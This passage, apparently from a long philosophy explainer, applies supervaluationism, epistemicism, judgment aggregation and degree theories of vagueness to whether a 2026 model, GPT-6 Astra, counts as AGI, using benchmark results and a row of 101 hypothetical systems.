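| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result from OpenAI |

Astra comes closest to passing on ARC-AGI-3, where it nearly completed the games in one set-up. The other rows are mostly untested. Marcus wrote on the day of the release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his remark, and a participant comments that his standard is quite high.

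The society also collects scores that OpenAI reported, such as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI, so a score becomes part of a precisification only when somebody sets one.

Credit for a result can also be unclear. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society points out that Astra may not be able to do alone what several systems did together.

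A precisification has to classify every system as AGI or not, but most of these tests give evidence in only one direction. Marcus and Brundage offered success at eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, but their agreement does not rule out that a system that managed only five is AGI. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite limitation, since ARC Prize denies that mastering the games proves AGI. Adding up passes and failures therefore does not settle whether a system is AGI unless somebody first turns each test into a definition, by stating that systems that pass are AGI and systems that fail are not.

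Even then, the meaning of "can" depends on how often Astra has to succeed. In Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Hu Zhe reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but only for 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. "Astra can do a day's work unaided" is therefore true if "can" requires a 50% success rate and false if it requires 80%. If both are acceptable readings of "can", then on this view the claim is neither true nor false, even though both figures are known.

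### Who decides which definitions are admissible

A claim is true only if it holds on every admissible definition, so admitting one more definition can stop it from being true. If a sceptic persuades the judge of the 101 systems to admit another cutoff, on which AGI begins at system 95, then system 90 is AGI on only 31 of 32 precisifications, and the claim that it is AGI is no longer true. The same happens for all 24 systems from 71 to 94. Admitting one very lax definition can similarly stop claims from being false. If AGI could begin at system 10, "system 30 is AGI" would no longer be false.

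For Astra, the strict definition could be ARC Prize's, with "any skill a human can" taken literally. One confirmed example of a skill that Astra cannot learn as fast as a child would then keep "Astra is AGI" from being true, however well Astra did on the other definitions.

The obvious remedy is to throw out definitions that are too strict, as the analyst firm Forrester tries to do with Marcus's ten tasks. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of raising the standard after he helped write a more modest definition. That definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), measures AI against a well-educated adult and uses a theory from psychometrics to divide intelligence into broad and narrow abilities.

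Forrester has a point, because the ten tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AGI means a system about as capable as people, a definition that required these tasks would exclude a system that matched an ordinary adult at everything. That is a reason to reject the tasks as a definition, but Marcus and Brundage did not say they were one. The tasks can still serve as a sign of AGI, since a system could fail them and still be AGI.

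One of the harder cases on the society's list is the coffee test, named after Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a body. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their definition of AGI, but somebody who builds robots might think a general intelligence should be able to do them. Supervaluationism doesn't settle which of them is right. An admissible definition has to respect the clear cases, but the clear cases are the ones on which all admissible definitions agree, so the theory needs an outside source for either the definitions or the clear cases. Fine and Keefe rely on how competent speakers use the word, but speakers disagree about "AGI", and some of them have money at stake.

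Huang's post is an example. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's campus there, and Huang sold the chips, as The Next Web (2026) observed. Brockman left the decision to readers. If everyone could add a definition, someone would always add one that Astra fails and someone else would add one that it passes, so no claim about whether Astra is AGI would ever be true or false. A judge therefore has to exclude some definitions, but "admissible" is itself vague, which makes criteria hard to write.

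### "Not definitely AGI" and "not AGI"

Hu Zhe argues that disagreement over how to define and evaluate AGI shows that Astra has not reached it, since people would have nothing to argue about if a system had really crossed the threshold. He lists four incompatible definitions, which concern economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of cognitive abilities, and the speeding up of scientific research, and he counts six evaluations that point to six different conclusions.

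The same reasoning would also prove the opposite. If Astra had clearly fallen short, there would be nothing to argue about either, so Hu would also have to conclude from the disagreement that Astra does not fall short. He can reasonably infer that Astra is not definitely AGI. "Definitely" here means "on every admissible precisification", so a system that is not definitely AGI may still be a borderline case.

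The slip is easy to make because classical logic seems to allow it. For a supervaluationist, truth is supertruth, so whenever "system 56 is AGI" is true, "system 56 is definitely AGI" is true as well. Ordinarily, if one statement's truth guarantees another's, the denial of the second guarantees the denial of the first. That inference fails here because "system 56 is not definitely AGI" is true, while "system 56 is not AGI" is neither true nor false.

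Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, raised failures of this kind as an objection. Conditional proof, for example, normally allows someone who has derived Q from P to assert "if P, then Q". A supervaluationist can derive "system 56 is definitely AGI" from "system 56 is AGI", but she cannot assert the conditional. System 56 is AGI on 16 of the cutoffs but not definitely AGI on any of them, so the conditional is false on those 16 and true only on the other 15.

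Proof by cases also fails. From the assumption that system 56 is AGI, it follows that it is definitely AGI, and from the assumption that it is not AGI, it follows that it is definitely not AGI. Since it either is or is not AGI, proof by cases would show that it is either definitely AGI or definitely not AGI, and there would be no borderline cases. Reductio ad absurdum, the rule of rejecting an assumption that leads to a contradiction, fails too.

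This weakens the claim that supervaluationists keep classical logic. Michael Dummett's alternative definition of validity avoids the problem by requiring an argument to preserve truth on each precisification separately, so "definitely AGI" no longer follows from "AGI". Williamson has other objections to it, and Delia Graff Fara showed that on a stronger notion of logical consequence, some of the rules fail even without the word "definitely". The problem matters little to someone judging a claim, as long as she doesn't assume that a system is AGI and then reason as if everyone had to agree that it is.

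### Unanimity, majority and "at least one"

An alternative to supervaluationism is to follow the majority of definitions, so that a single dissenting definition can't block a verdict. List and colleagues analyze this choice using the mathematical field of judgment aggregation, which studies how courts and committees can combine their members' opinions. They treat each definition of a word as a member with a complete and consistent set of opinions. Supervaluationism is then the rule that a statement is true overall only if it is true on every definition.

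This table illustrates a defect in majority voting, using invented results for two new systems, X and Y. The three definitions of AGI test paid work, learning efficiency, and the abilities of a well-educated adult. The pattern of results follows an example in the paper.

| Definition or rule | X is AGI | Y is AGI | Both are AGI | At least one is AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | True | True | True | True |
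| Learning efficiency | True | False | False | True |
| Well-educated adult | False | True | False | True |
| Majority | True | True | False | True |
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | Neither | True |
| Subvaluationism | Both | Both | Both | True |

Each definition is consistent by itself, but under majority rule X is AGI, Y is AGI, and it is false that both are. A forecasting site that asked these as three separate questions and settled each by majority would give contradictory answers. Requiring unanimity leaves those three claims open but still settles that at least one of the two systems is AGI, because that is true on every definition.

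The last row of the table shows subvaluationism, which reverses the supervaluationist rule. A statement is true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification, and false if it is false on at least one, so it can be both. If the precisifications disagree about X, "X is AGI" and "X is not AGI" are both true. "X is and is not AGI" is never true, because it is false on every precisification. The logician Stanisław Jaśkowski worked out the logic for this before anyone had proposed supervaluationism for vague words.

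Subvaluationists can therefore accept every premise of the sorites argument and reject the reasoning. In the step from system 70 to system 71, the first premise, "System 70 is not AGI", is true on the cutoff at 71. The second, "If system 70 is not AGI, then system 71 is not AGI", is true on the other 30 cutoffs. The conclusion, "System 71 is not AGI", is true on none. It does not follow from the premises because they are true on different cutoffs. This is awkward for a judge, who could find for both sides of the bet on system 56 and could not safely combine two findings to reach a third.

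List and colleagues prove that the focus on these two theories is no accident. They set out five conditions that a rule for combining definitions might reasonably meet:

- The rule gives a result whatever complete and consistent verdicts the definitions yield.
- Whatever follows logically from true statements is true.
- If the definitions agree about every statement, their shared verdicts stand.
- The overall verdict on a statement depends only on the verdicts on that statement.
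- Every definition can make a difference in at least one situation.

Supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five. The proof depends on which groups of definitions are enough to make a statement true, and List and colleagues show that these groups must be the same for every statement. Suppose any two of the three definitions were enough, and that X met the paid-work and learning definitions while Y met the paid-work and well-educated-adult definitions. "X is AGI" and "Y is AGI" would both be true, so "X and Y are both AGI" would have to be true as well. But that statement holds only on the paid-work definition, so that definition would be enough by itself.

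In general, the overlap of any two sufficient groups must also be sufficient. With finitely many definitions, one smallest sufficient group therefore lies inside all the others. A definition outside that group would never make a difference, so the group must include every definition. The uniqueness result also holds for infinitely many definitions, though the proof is subtler.

If the second condition is replaced by its mirror image, which concerns what follows from rejecting statements, subvaluationism becomes the only possible rule. If every statement has to be either true or false and never both, no rule meets the conditions. Dropping the requirement that every definition matters then leaves only rules that let a single definition decide everything. List and colleagues call this a dictatorship and compare it to epistemicism, since epistemicists think one of the apparently acceptable boundaries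 is the correct one. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting has the same structure.

These results depend on the five conditions. The fourth seems the easiest to give up, because people often settle the simple questions first and infer the rest from those answers. A judge could decide by a majority of the definitions that X is AGI, do the same for Y, and then infer that both are. Her verdicts would be consistent, but the claim that both are AGI would be false on two of the three definitions, and she might get different answers if she put different questions to the vote.

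She could also demand a larger majority. If she must rule on X, on Y and on both together, requiring more than two thirds of the definitions to agree guarantees consistent rulings, because any three majorities of that size share at least one definition. With only three definitions, all three must agree. The threshold rises with the number of connected questions. Ruling on each of ten systems and on whether all ten are AGI would require more than ten elevenths. Even then, two claims might each pass while their combination did not, so the judge could not always conclude from her rulings that both claims were true.

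Simple majorities do give consistent verdicts, with no gaps, on the row of 101 systems. All 31 cutoffs lie along one line, and List and colleagues show that in such a case the majority always agrees with the middle cutoff, which here is 56. System 56 is AGI on 16 cutoffs and system 55 on 15, so the majority draws a sharp boundary between two systems that hardly differ. Real definitions of AGI are unlikely to line up like this, because they can rank two systems in opposite orders.

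### What a judge should do

A judge who accepts supervaluationism should settle which definitions are admissible before she looks at the results, because afterwards each side will know which extra definition would help it. She should then check the claim against every admissible definition, ruling it true if it holds on all of them and false if it holds on none. If the definitions disagree, she should say so and name the ones that cause the split. In the row of 101 systems, she can rule on 71 but not on the other 30.

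She should not report a split among definitions as a "no". On the evidence of September 2026, she could hardly have ruled it true that Astra was AGI, because no result had been reported for the Charter's test and ARC Prize's strict wording was among the admissible definitions. But she could have ruled it false only if Astra failed every admissible definition, and nobody had shown that. Some definitions were unsettled only for lack of a result that a test could supply.

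The wording of a contract can matter more than the theory. Suppose one contract pays only if it is true that AGI has arrived, and another pays unless it is false. Both pay for system 90 and neither pays for system 20. For system 56, where the claim is neither true nor false, the first pays nothing and the second pays in full. If the contract does not cover such cases, the judge has to go beyond the theory, perhaps by cancelling the bet or asking a panel.

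Courts often have no such option. List and colleagues mention a nineteenth-century New York case in which a fish oil inspector demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. Whales were fish in the everyday sense of the word, but zoologists classed them as mammals, so "whale oil is fish oil" was true on one meaning and false on the other. The court adopted the everyday meaning and found for the inspector. A supervaluationist can accept that ruling as a choice between two admissible meanings but would deny that the court had discovered which one was correct.

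## Epistemicism: a sharp boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists think "AGI" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. They therefore think "system 56 is AGI" is either true or false, whereas supervaluationists think it is neither.

The idea goes back to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus in the third century BC. Its best-known modern defences are Roy Sorensen's *Blindspots* (1988) and Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994). Williamson argues that there is a grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into something else. Epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe, but they accept it because it lets them keep ordinary logic and answer the sorites argument simply by saying that one of the hundred conditionals is false. If the first AGI is system 56, the false one is "If system 55 is not AGI, then system 56 is not AGI", and the other 99 are true.

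### The argument from bivalence

Williamson's main argument starts from two principles that look trivial:

- "System 55 is AGI" is true if and only if system 55 is AGI.
- "System 55 is AGI" is false if and only if system 55 is not AGI.

Suppose the sentence is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that system 55 is not AGI. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that system 55 is not AGI. These conclusions contradict each other, so the sentence must be true or false. The same argument applies to every other system in the row, so one of them must be the first AGI.

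Supervaluationists reject the two principles because by "true" they mean supertrue. On 15 of the 31 cutoffs, system 55 is AGI, although the sentence "System 55 is AGI" is not supertrue. Williamson replies that this is not the ordinary notion of truth, since someone who says that system 55 is AGI is right as long as system 55 is AGI.

Wright's *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1994) suggests a different response to Williamson's argument. Wright treats a borderline case as one that speakers have left open, so two competent people can give opposite verdicts without either being at fault. He therefore denies that a borderline statement is neither true nor false, since that would make both "yes" and "no" mistakes. Williamson's argument is against the claim that bivalence fails, which Wright doesn't make, but Wright can't claim that bivalence holds either.

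Another of Sorensen's arguments, about two clones who grow from short to tall at the same rate, works just as well for AI. Suppose two identical systems improve in the same way, except that one starts a second earlier. It seems that the one with the head start must become AGI first, and at that moment only a second's progress separates a system that is AGI from one that is not. The head start could be as small as you like, so the boundary must be perfectly sharp.

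Wright answers that starting first guarantees finishing first only if the finish is at least as exact as the start. Water that starts to evaporate sooner is gone sooner, because "no water left" is exact. "Tall" may be too coarse for a second's growth to make a difference, and "AGI" may be similarly coarse. This seems right. The head start keeps one system slightly ahead in capability, but the dispute is over whether that system also becomes AGI slightly earlier.

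As a fallback, Williamson argues that classical logic has been so successful elsewhere that it is sensible to keep it and accept hidden boundaries. This is a respectable reason for epistemicism, but it rests on weighing the theory's benefits against its drawbacks and doesn't prove that the boundaries exist.

### Why nobody can find the boundary

Williamson holds that a word's meaning depends on the whole pattern of its use, including what speakers would say in situations that never come up. For "AGI", that pattern includes research papers, headlines and arguments between friends, and what people would say about systems that nobody has built. No one can survey all this, and no one knows how it fixes a boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks the boundary is as unpredictable as long-term weather, which a butterfly in Tokyo could in principle change.

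If the boundary depends on so many small things, it could easily have been somewhere else. A correct belief about a case very close to it would then be true by luck, and so would not be knowledge. Similarly, someone who judges the number of sweets in a jar by eye, and could easily be wrong by 50, doesn't know that it holds more than 500 unless it holds more than 550. Williamson generalises this into the margin-for-error principle, on which someone knows that a word applies to a case only if it also applies to all sufficiently similar cases.

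Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, distinguishes two ways in which a true belief could easily have been false. "Jack is bald" might have been false because Jack had more hair, or because people used "bald" a little more strictly, which would have changed its meaning. He thinks the second possibility is what prevents knowledge in borderline cases. Someone who correctly says that system 60 is AGI could easily have said the same thing and been wrong, because the boundary of "AGI" could easily have been at 61.

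### The margin worked out on the 101 systems

Suppose the hidden cutoff is system 56, so that systems 56 to 100 are AGI and systems 0 to 55 are not. Suppose also that small differences in how people use the term "AGI" could easily have moved the cutoff by up to 15 places either way, to anywhere from 41 to 71.

One can know whether a system is AGI only if one's judgment would be correct wherever in that range the cutoff might have fallen. The highest cutoff in the range is 56 + 15 = 71, so one can know that a system is AGI only from system 71 up. The lowest is 56 − 15 = 41, so one can know that a system is not AGI only up to system 40.

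Knowing that one knows requires a second margin of 15. System 71 is the lowest that one can know is AGI, so one can know that one knows this only from 71 + 15 = 86 up. Similarly, system 40 is the highest that one can know is not AGI, and one can know that one knows this only from 40 − 15 = 25 down.

| Systems | AGI? | Can anyone know? | Can anyone know that they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
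| 26 to 40 | No | Yes | No |
| 41 to 55 | No | No | No |
| 56 to 70 | Yes | No | No |
| 71 to 85 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 86 to 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the last two columns means only that vagueness is no obstacle. Someone who has never tested system 90 may still not know that it is AGI.

A supervaluationist would allow the same 31 possible cutoffs but treat them as equally good, whereas an epistemicist thinks 30 of them are wrong.

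A third margin would begin at 86 + 15 = 101, which is past the end of the row, so nobody could know that they know that they know that even system 100 is AGI. Epistemicists can use this result, absurd as it sounds, to explain higher-order vagueness. On their account, people can't find the edge of the borderline region because they can't tell exactly where their own knowledge stops. Williamson's *Précis of 'Vagueness'* (1997) presents higher-order vagueness as a prediction of his explanation.

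The second margin also prevents an engineer from calculating the cutoff as a midpoint. If she knew that the possible cutoffs ran from 41 to 71, and that the margin was the same on both sides, she could take the midpoint, 56. But to know that the range ended at 71, she would have to know that system 71 was a case she could know about, and she can't know that about any system below 86.

Wright objects that margins for error explain why nobody can know where the boundary is, but not why nobody can rule out particular places. For example, it isn't obvious why an expert couldn't discover that the boundary doesn't fall between systems 57 and 58. The version based on use seems to have an answer. The boundary could easily have fallen between those two systems, so a belief that it doesn't would be true only by luck.

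Other critics question the margins themselves. In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, Cohen (2023) argues that a margin for error applies to what someone learns from a single inexact observation, not to everything she knows. He uses this to defend the principle that anyone who knows something can know that she knows it. If his point carries over from perception to vague words, the figure of 86 no longer follows. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns give cases in which a belief counts as knowledge even though the words expressing it could easily have meant something slightly different. If they are right, the figures of 71 and 40 are also in doubt, and epistemicists need another explanation of why nobody can know about system 60. Sorensen's explanation is that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false, so an investigator has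 nothing to find. But that makes it harder to understand how the statement can be true or false at all.

### What this means for "AGI has arrived"

Suppose the best existing system is number 60. Someone who announces that AGI has arrived is right, and a sceptic who denies it is wrong, but neither knows it. If the best system is number 50, the sceptic is right, again by luck. There is also a first moment at which a system counts as AGI, and it may pass without anyone being able to tell.

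Benchmarks can't reveal that moment. They can show what a system can do, and so roughly where it belongs in the row, but where the boundary lies is a fact about the word "AGI". ARC Prize could learn a lot about GPT-6 Astra by testing it on a thousand more games and still not know where the boundary is.

This is different from ordinary ignorance of a system's abilities. If we don't know how well Astra would do on GDPval, we can run the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case a relative borderline case when only a particular method leaves it unclear. For example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can work out his body mass index. An absolute borderline case remains unclear whatever method anyone uses. Epistemicists are talking about absolute borderline cases, which are not what many people have in mind when they say it is "too early to tell" whether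 a model is AGI.

On this view, people should assert neither side of a borderline case. Someone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that she doesn't know it is seaworthy, and two people arguing about whether system 60 is AGI should likewise both become agnostic. They can still give odds, because there is a fact to be uncertain about. If the 31 possible cutoffs are equally likely, the probability that system 56 is AGI is 16/31, or about 52%. For system 70 it is 30/31, or about 97%, although nobody can know that system 70 is AGI. The equal weights are only an assumption, and people betting on a fact that nobody can know would still need a way to settle the bet.

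Some philosophers think it makes no sense to have odds on where a cutoff lies. Nicholas Smith denies that anyone can guess that the 400th hair is the threshold for baldness, and Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just become old. It would be just as odd to worry that AGI had begun at 3.14 that morning. An epistemicist can reply that someone who accepts that there is a cutoff somewhere from 41 to 71, and who bets against each of the 31 positions, is certain to lose one bet. She should therefore give at least some of the positions a small probability, even if she normally ignores it. But this reply works only for people who accept that there is a cutoff, and Smith and Field do not.

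### How a change in use moves the boundary

If use fixes the boundary, a change in use can move it. Suppose companies and newspapers begin to call weaker systems AGI, the public follows, and the cutoff drops from 56 to 50. "System 53 is AGI" used to be false and is now true, even though system 53 can't do anything new.

People who denied that AGI had arrived, before the boundary of "AGI" shifted, were not mistaken. They used the word with its old boundary and said something true. Similarly, someone who calls Jack bald under a strict standard makes a different claim from someone who does so under a relaxed one. "AGI has arrived" can therefore become true because systems improve or because people use the word more loosely. Anyone who compares a claim from 2026 with one from 2030 needs to ask which of these happened, but according to epistemicism it can be impossible to find out, because nobody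 can survey the use of the word in either year.

One speaker has little power to move the boundary. Jensen Huang's post that "AGI has arrived" reached many readers, but it is a tiny part of how people use the term, so he could hardly have made his claim true just by making it. Delia Graff Fara defended a version of epistemicism in which the boundary also shifts with speakers' interests, which brings her view close to contextualism.

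### Can loose use fix an exact point?

People use "AGI" so loosely that it is hard to see how their use could set the boundary at system 56 rather than 55 or 57. *Vague So Untrue* defends a view opposed to epistemicism, that neither use nor anything else that determines meaning makes "red" stand for one exact property.

Williamson replies that nobody, whatever their theory of vagueness, knows how to work out meaning from use. He claims only that two words can't differ in meaning unless something in their use or surroundings differs too. Rosanna Keefe points out that this is much too weak. Nobody could work out an exam's pass mark from a rule that identical scripts must get identical marks. Keefe's argument seems stronger, because Williamson's reply shows at most that use might fix an exact boundary in some way that nobody understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the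 way use fixes the boundary would also have to be unknowable. We could test a proposed formula only by checking whether it gave the right boundaries, and nobody knows what those are.

A related objection is that usage may be evenly divided. Suppose half of all informed speakers call system 55 AGI and half deny it, with equal confidence and equally good reasons. Their usage then seems to favour neither answer. Williamson replies that truth and falsity differ in that a statement needs something to make it true and is otherwise false by default, so system 55 is not AGI.

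Williamson gives the example of an invented word, "dommal", which applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. Nobody has said whether it applies to cats. He concludes that a cat is not a dommal, because nothing makes it one. Wright answers with the example of a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a PhD, and then adjourns. Dr Smith has a PhD, but it would be silly to tell her that the committee has rejected her, since it has not yet decided about her.

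The default rule also gives conflicting answers for opposite words. Suppose people had coined "pre-AGI" for systems that fall short of AGI, and speakers were evenly split about applying it to system 55. By default, system 55 would not be pre-AGI, so it would be AGI. An epistemicist can say that "AGI" takes priority because people define "pre-AGI" in terms of it. But then whether system 55 is AGI depends on which of the two words people happened to define first.

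Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, proposes an epistemicism that better fits how loosely people use words. He keeps bivalence but denies that a vague word has a single boundary. He compares such a word to wallpaper that fades from black to white but consists entirely of black and white dots. The dots mix in the grey region, so no line separates the two colours. On this view, system 48 might be AGI, system 49 might not be, and system 50 might be AGI again. Because the row is finite, it would still contain a lowest-numbered AGI, but that system would not be an important threshold if better systems after it fell short of AGI.

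Watson's account resembles the way people talk about borderline cases. But it gives up the principle that any system at least as good in every respect as an AGI is also AGI, which a judge would almost certainly need. Watson also imagines a jury of ideal speakers deciding each case, and he counts a statement as true unless the jury agrees that it is false, which is the reverse of Williamson's default. If two epistemicists can choose opposite defaults and neither conflicts with anything people say, the way people use words probably doesn't settle which default is right.

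Wright also objects to how epistemicism treats words such as "roughly", which people add to be inexact. Someone who defines AGI as a system "roughly as capable as people" is trying to leave some slack, but an epistemicist has to say that person has swapped one exact condition for a wider one whose limits they can't know. Wright argues that nobody who says "roughly" expects science to discover its limits, whereas people who said "water" before modern chemistry could intend it to stand for whatever the stuff turned out to be and leave the details to science.

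Some speakers may use "AGI" more like "water", intending it to refer to a natural threshold in general intelligence if there is one, perhaps a point beyond which a system can learn anything people can. But researchers could then hope to find the threshold by experiment, and their present uncertainty would be ordinary ignorance.

### Could machine learning find the boundary?

Wright imagines a row of canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before. Nobody can tell by eye which is the last one under six feet, and a margin for error explains why, but anyone with a tape measure can find out. Margins for error therefore explain only why people can't find a boundary by their usual methods. Epistemicists still have to explain why nobody could invent a better method for finding the boundary of "tall" or "AGI".

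People have been wrong before in thinking that a question could not be answered. A snake's tail, for example, starts where the ribs end, although the question of where it starts sounds unanswerable. Williamson himself left open whether beings with much greater cognitive powers than ours could know the truth about our borderline cases.

In 2022 the philosophers Alison Duncan Kerr and Kevin Scharp argued that technology could provide a way to find the boundaries of vague words. Companies such as Google and Facebook collect enormous amounts of data about what people say and do, and machine learning can find patterns in it. Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary, which lets a user point her phone at a wall, ask whether it is mauve, and learn that it is lavender. They admit that no such app exists, but they think one is possible, and that if it could make even one word slightly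 less vague, epistemicists would be wrong to call the boundaries unknowable.

They also dispute Williamson's picture of meaning. Linguists work out what a word means mostly from a narrow set of judgements, such as which sentences follow from, mean the same as or contradict each other, rather than from everything people say with the word. Calling a window a door by mistake doesn't change the meaning of "door". If only these stable patterns matter, there is less evidence to collect, and small accidents of use would not move the boundary. Williamson's margins for error would then shrink or disappear.

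Kerr and Scharp attribute only some borderline cases to ignorance, so they are not epistemicists. They think others arise because speakers or the world leave the matter open. "Technological epistemicism" is their name for the view that technology will eventually remove all the ignorance, and they don't claim to know whether it is true. They add that people would accept an app's verdicts only if it could explain them, for example by showing which features of the wall counted most.

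The argument is a fair challenge to the claim that hidden boundaries must stay hidden, but it faces a dilemma. If only the linguists' narrower evidence fixes meaning, it doesn't seem to fix an exact boundary. Everyone may agree that "system 55 is AGI" implies "system 55 can learn new skills" and contradicts "system 55 is not AGI", but that doesn't settle whether AGI begins at system 55 or 56. If the finer details of use also matter, Williamson's worries about surveying them apply again.

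A classifier, meaning a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, doesn't solve this problem. It will draw a line, but where the line falls depends on its designers' choices, such as whether it should apply a term when 50% of speakers would or only when 80% would. To check which choice was right, the designers would need borderline cases with known answers, and there are none. Kerr and Scharp use the example of a program that learns to identify orchids from plants that botanists have labelled. Botanists can check the program's answer for an unfamiliar plant by testing the plant's genes, but no test of system 55 would show whether "AGI" applies to it.

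The boundary of "AGI" would also be much harder to estimate than that of "mauve". People have called countless things mauve, and walls differ in only a few relevant ways. Only a small number of AI systems have been serious candidates for AGI, and they differ in many ways, so the data would fit many boundaries equally well. Because speakers disagree about the definition, whoever designed the algorithm would have to decide whose use to count, which is much the same problem as deciding which definitions are admissible. Use may also change before anyone has collected enough data, and a boundary estimated from 2024 headlines might be out of date by 2026.

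Such a program could still be useful. It could report that 70% of informed speakers call a certain system AGI, or that the share has doubled in a year. Williamson would deny that either figure locates the boundary, because he doesn't equate truth with majority opinion. If a trusted program announced that AGI begins at system 56, people might start to use the word that way. Their new usage would make the announcement true, even if the boundary had been at system 60 before.

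## Degree theories: saying how true a claim is

Degree theorists think a claim about a borderline system, such as "system 56 is AGI", is true to some degree between 0 (wholly false) and 1 (wholly true), rather than "true", "false" or "neither".

The idea that truth comes in degrees is natural for words like "bald", which themselves come in degrees. If John is balder than Jo, then "John is bald" seems truer than "Jo is bald". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Nicholas Smith accepts degrees of truth. Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh developed logics with degrees of truth, called fuzzy logics, in the 1960s and 1970s.

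Degrees of truth differ from probabilities. Suppose a closed box contains either system 20 or system 90, with equal chances. The probability that the system in the box is AGI is 0.5, but the claim that it is AGI is already wholly true or wholly false, and opening the box would show which. "System 56 is AGI" can still be half true after someone has tested system 56 exhaustively.

### The rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if"

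The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised the standard rules for calculating how true a compound statement is from how true its parts are. In these rules, *a* and *b* are the degrees of truth of A and B.

| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − *a* |
| A and B | The smaller of *a* and *b* |
| A or B | The larger of *a* and *b* |
| If A, then B | 1 if *b* is at least as large as *a*; otherwise 1 − (*a* − *b*) |

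Under the last rule, the truth value of "if A, then B" is 1 minus any drop in truth value from A to B. If A is true to degree 0.8 and B to degree 0.7, the conditional is true to degree 0.9.

The simplest way to assign degrees of truth across the row of 101 systems is to have them rise in a straight line. "System *n* is AGI" is true to degree 0 up to system 40, (*n* − 40)/31 from system 41 to system 70, and 1 from system 71 on. The claim is then true to degree 0.32 for system 50, 0.52 for system 56 and 0.97 for system 70.

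One step of the sorites argument is "If system 55 is not AGI, then system 56 is not AGI". The first half is true to degree 16/31 and the second to degree 15/31, so the conditional is true to degree 30/31, or about 0.97. All 31 steps from system 40 to system 71 are true to this degree, and the other 69 steps are wholly true. "System 40 is not AGI" is true to degree 1, and the degree falls by 1/31 with each step, so "System 71 is not AGI" is true to degree 0.

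This explains why each step looks safe even though the whole chain isn't. People easily mistake 0.97 for 1, and the mistake does no harm unless they repeat it many times in a row.

Degree theorists disagree about whether to blame the argument's premises or its reasoning. If a valid argument only has to preserve full truth, the reasoning is valid, but 31 of the premises are slightly less than fully true. In 1976 Kenton Machina proposed a stricter test, which requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. The step from system 55 to system 56 fails this test because its premises are true to degrees 0.52 and 0.97, while its conclusion is true only to degree 0.48.

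The explanation also depends on the word "if". Someone could reword the same step as "It is not the case that system 55 falls short of AGI and system 56 doesn't", and most people would hear no difference. But "system 55 is not AGI" and "system 56 is AGI" are each true to degree 0.52, so joining them with "and" gives a claim true to degree 0.52, and its denial is true to degree 0.48. The theory therefore makes the reworded premise less than half true, even though it still sounds almost certain.

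### "It is AGI and it is not"

By the same rules, "system 56 is AGI and system 56 is not AGI" is true to degree 0.48. Most philosophers think a contradiction is wholly false, and *Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley, 2011) notes that critics such as Williamson often object to fuzzy theories because of this result. "System 56 either is AGI or is not" is true to only degree 0.52.

Like Strong Kleene logic, the rules also ignore the links between cases. The rule for "and" uses only the degrees of the two halves, so "System 50 is AGI and system 60 is not" is true to degree 0.32 when it should be wholly false.

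### Edgington's verities

Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, keeps degrees but drops that rule. Her degrees, which she calls verities, measure how close a statement is to being clearly true, and they follow the rules of probability. One way to picture a statement's verity is as the share of the 31 admissible cutoffs for "AGI" on which the statement is true, with each cutoff weighted equally.

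| Statement | Łukasiewicz degree | Verity |
|---|---|---|
| System 56 is AGI | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| System 56 is AGI and it is not | 0.48 | 0 |
| System 56 is AGI or it is not | 0.52 | 1 |
| System 50 is AGI and system 60 is not | 0.32 | 0 |
| System 56 is AGI and system 55 is not | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Some system is AGI and the one before it is not | 0.52 | 1 |

Verities get rid of the half-true contradiction and preserve the links between cases. But the verities of an "and" statement's parts don't determine the verity of the whole. "System 56 is AGI" and "system 55 is not AGI" each have verity 0.52, but the two joined by "and" have verity 0.03, because only one possible cutoff falls between the two systems.

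The explanation of the sorites argument still holds, and it no longer depends on how the argument is worded. In any classically valid argument, the conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by no more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. The reworded step from system 55 to system 56 has a verity of 30/31, a shortfall of 1/31. Two such steps add only 2/31 to the conclusion's possible shortfall, but 31 of them add 1, so the conclusion can have a verity of 0.

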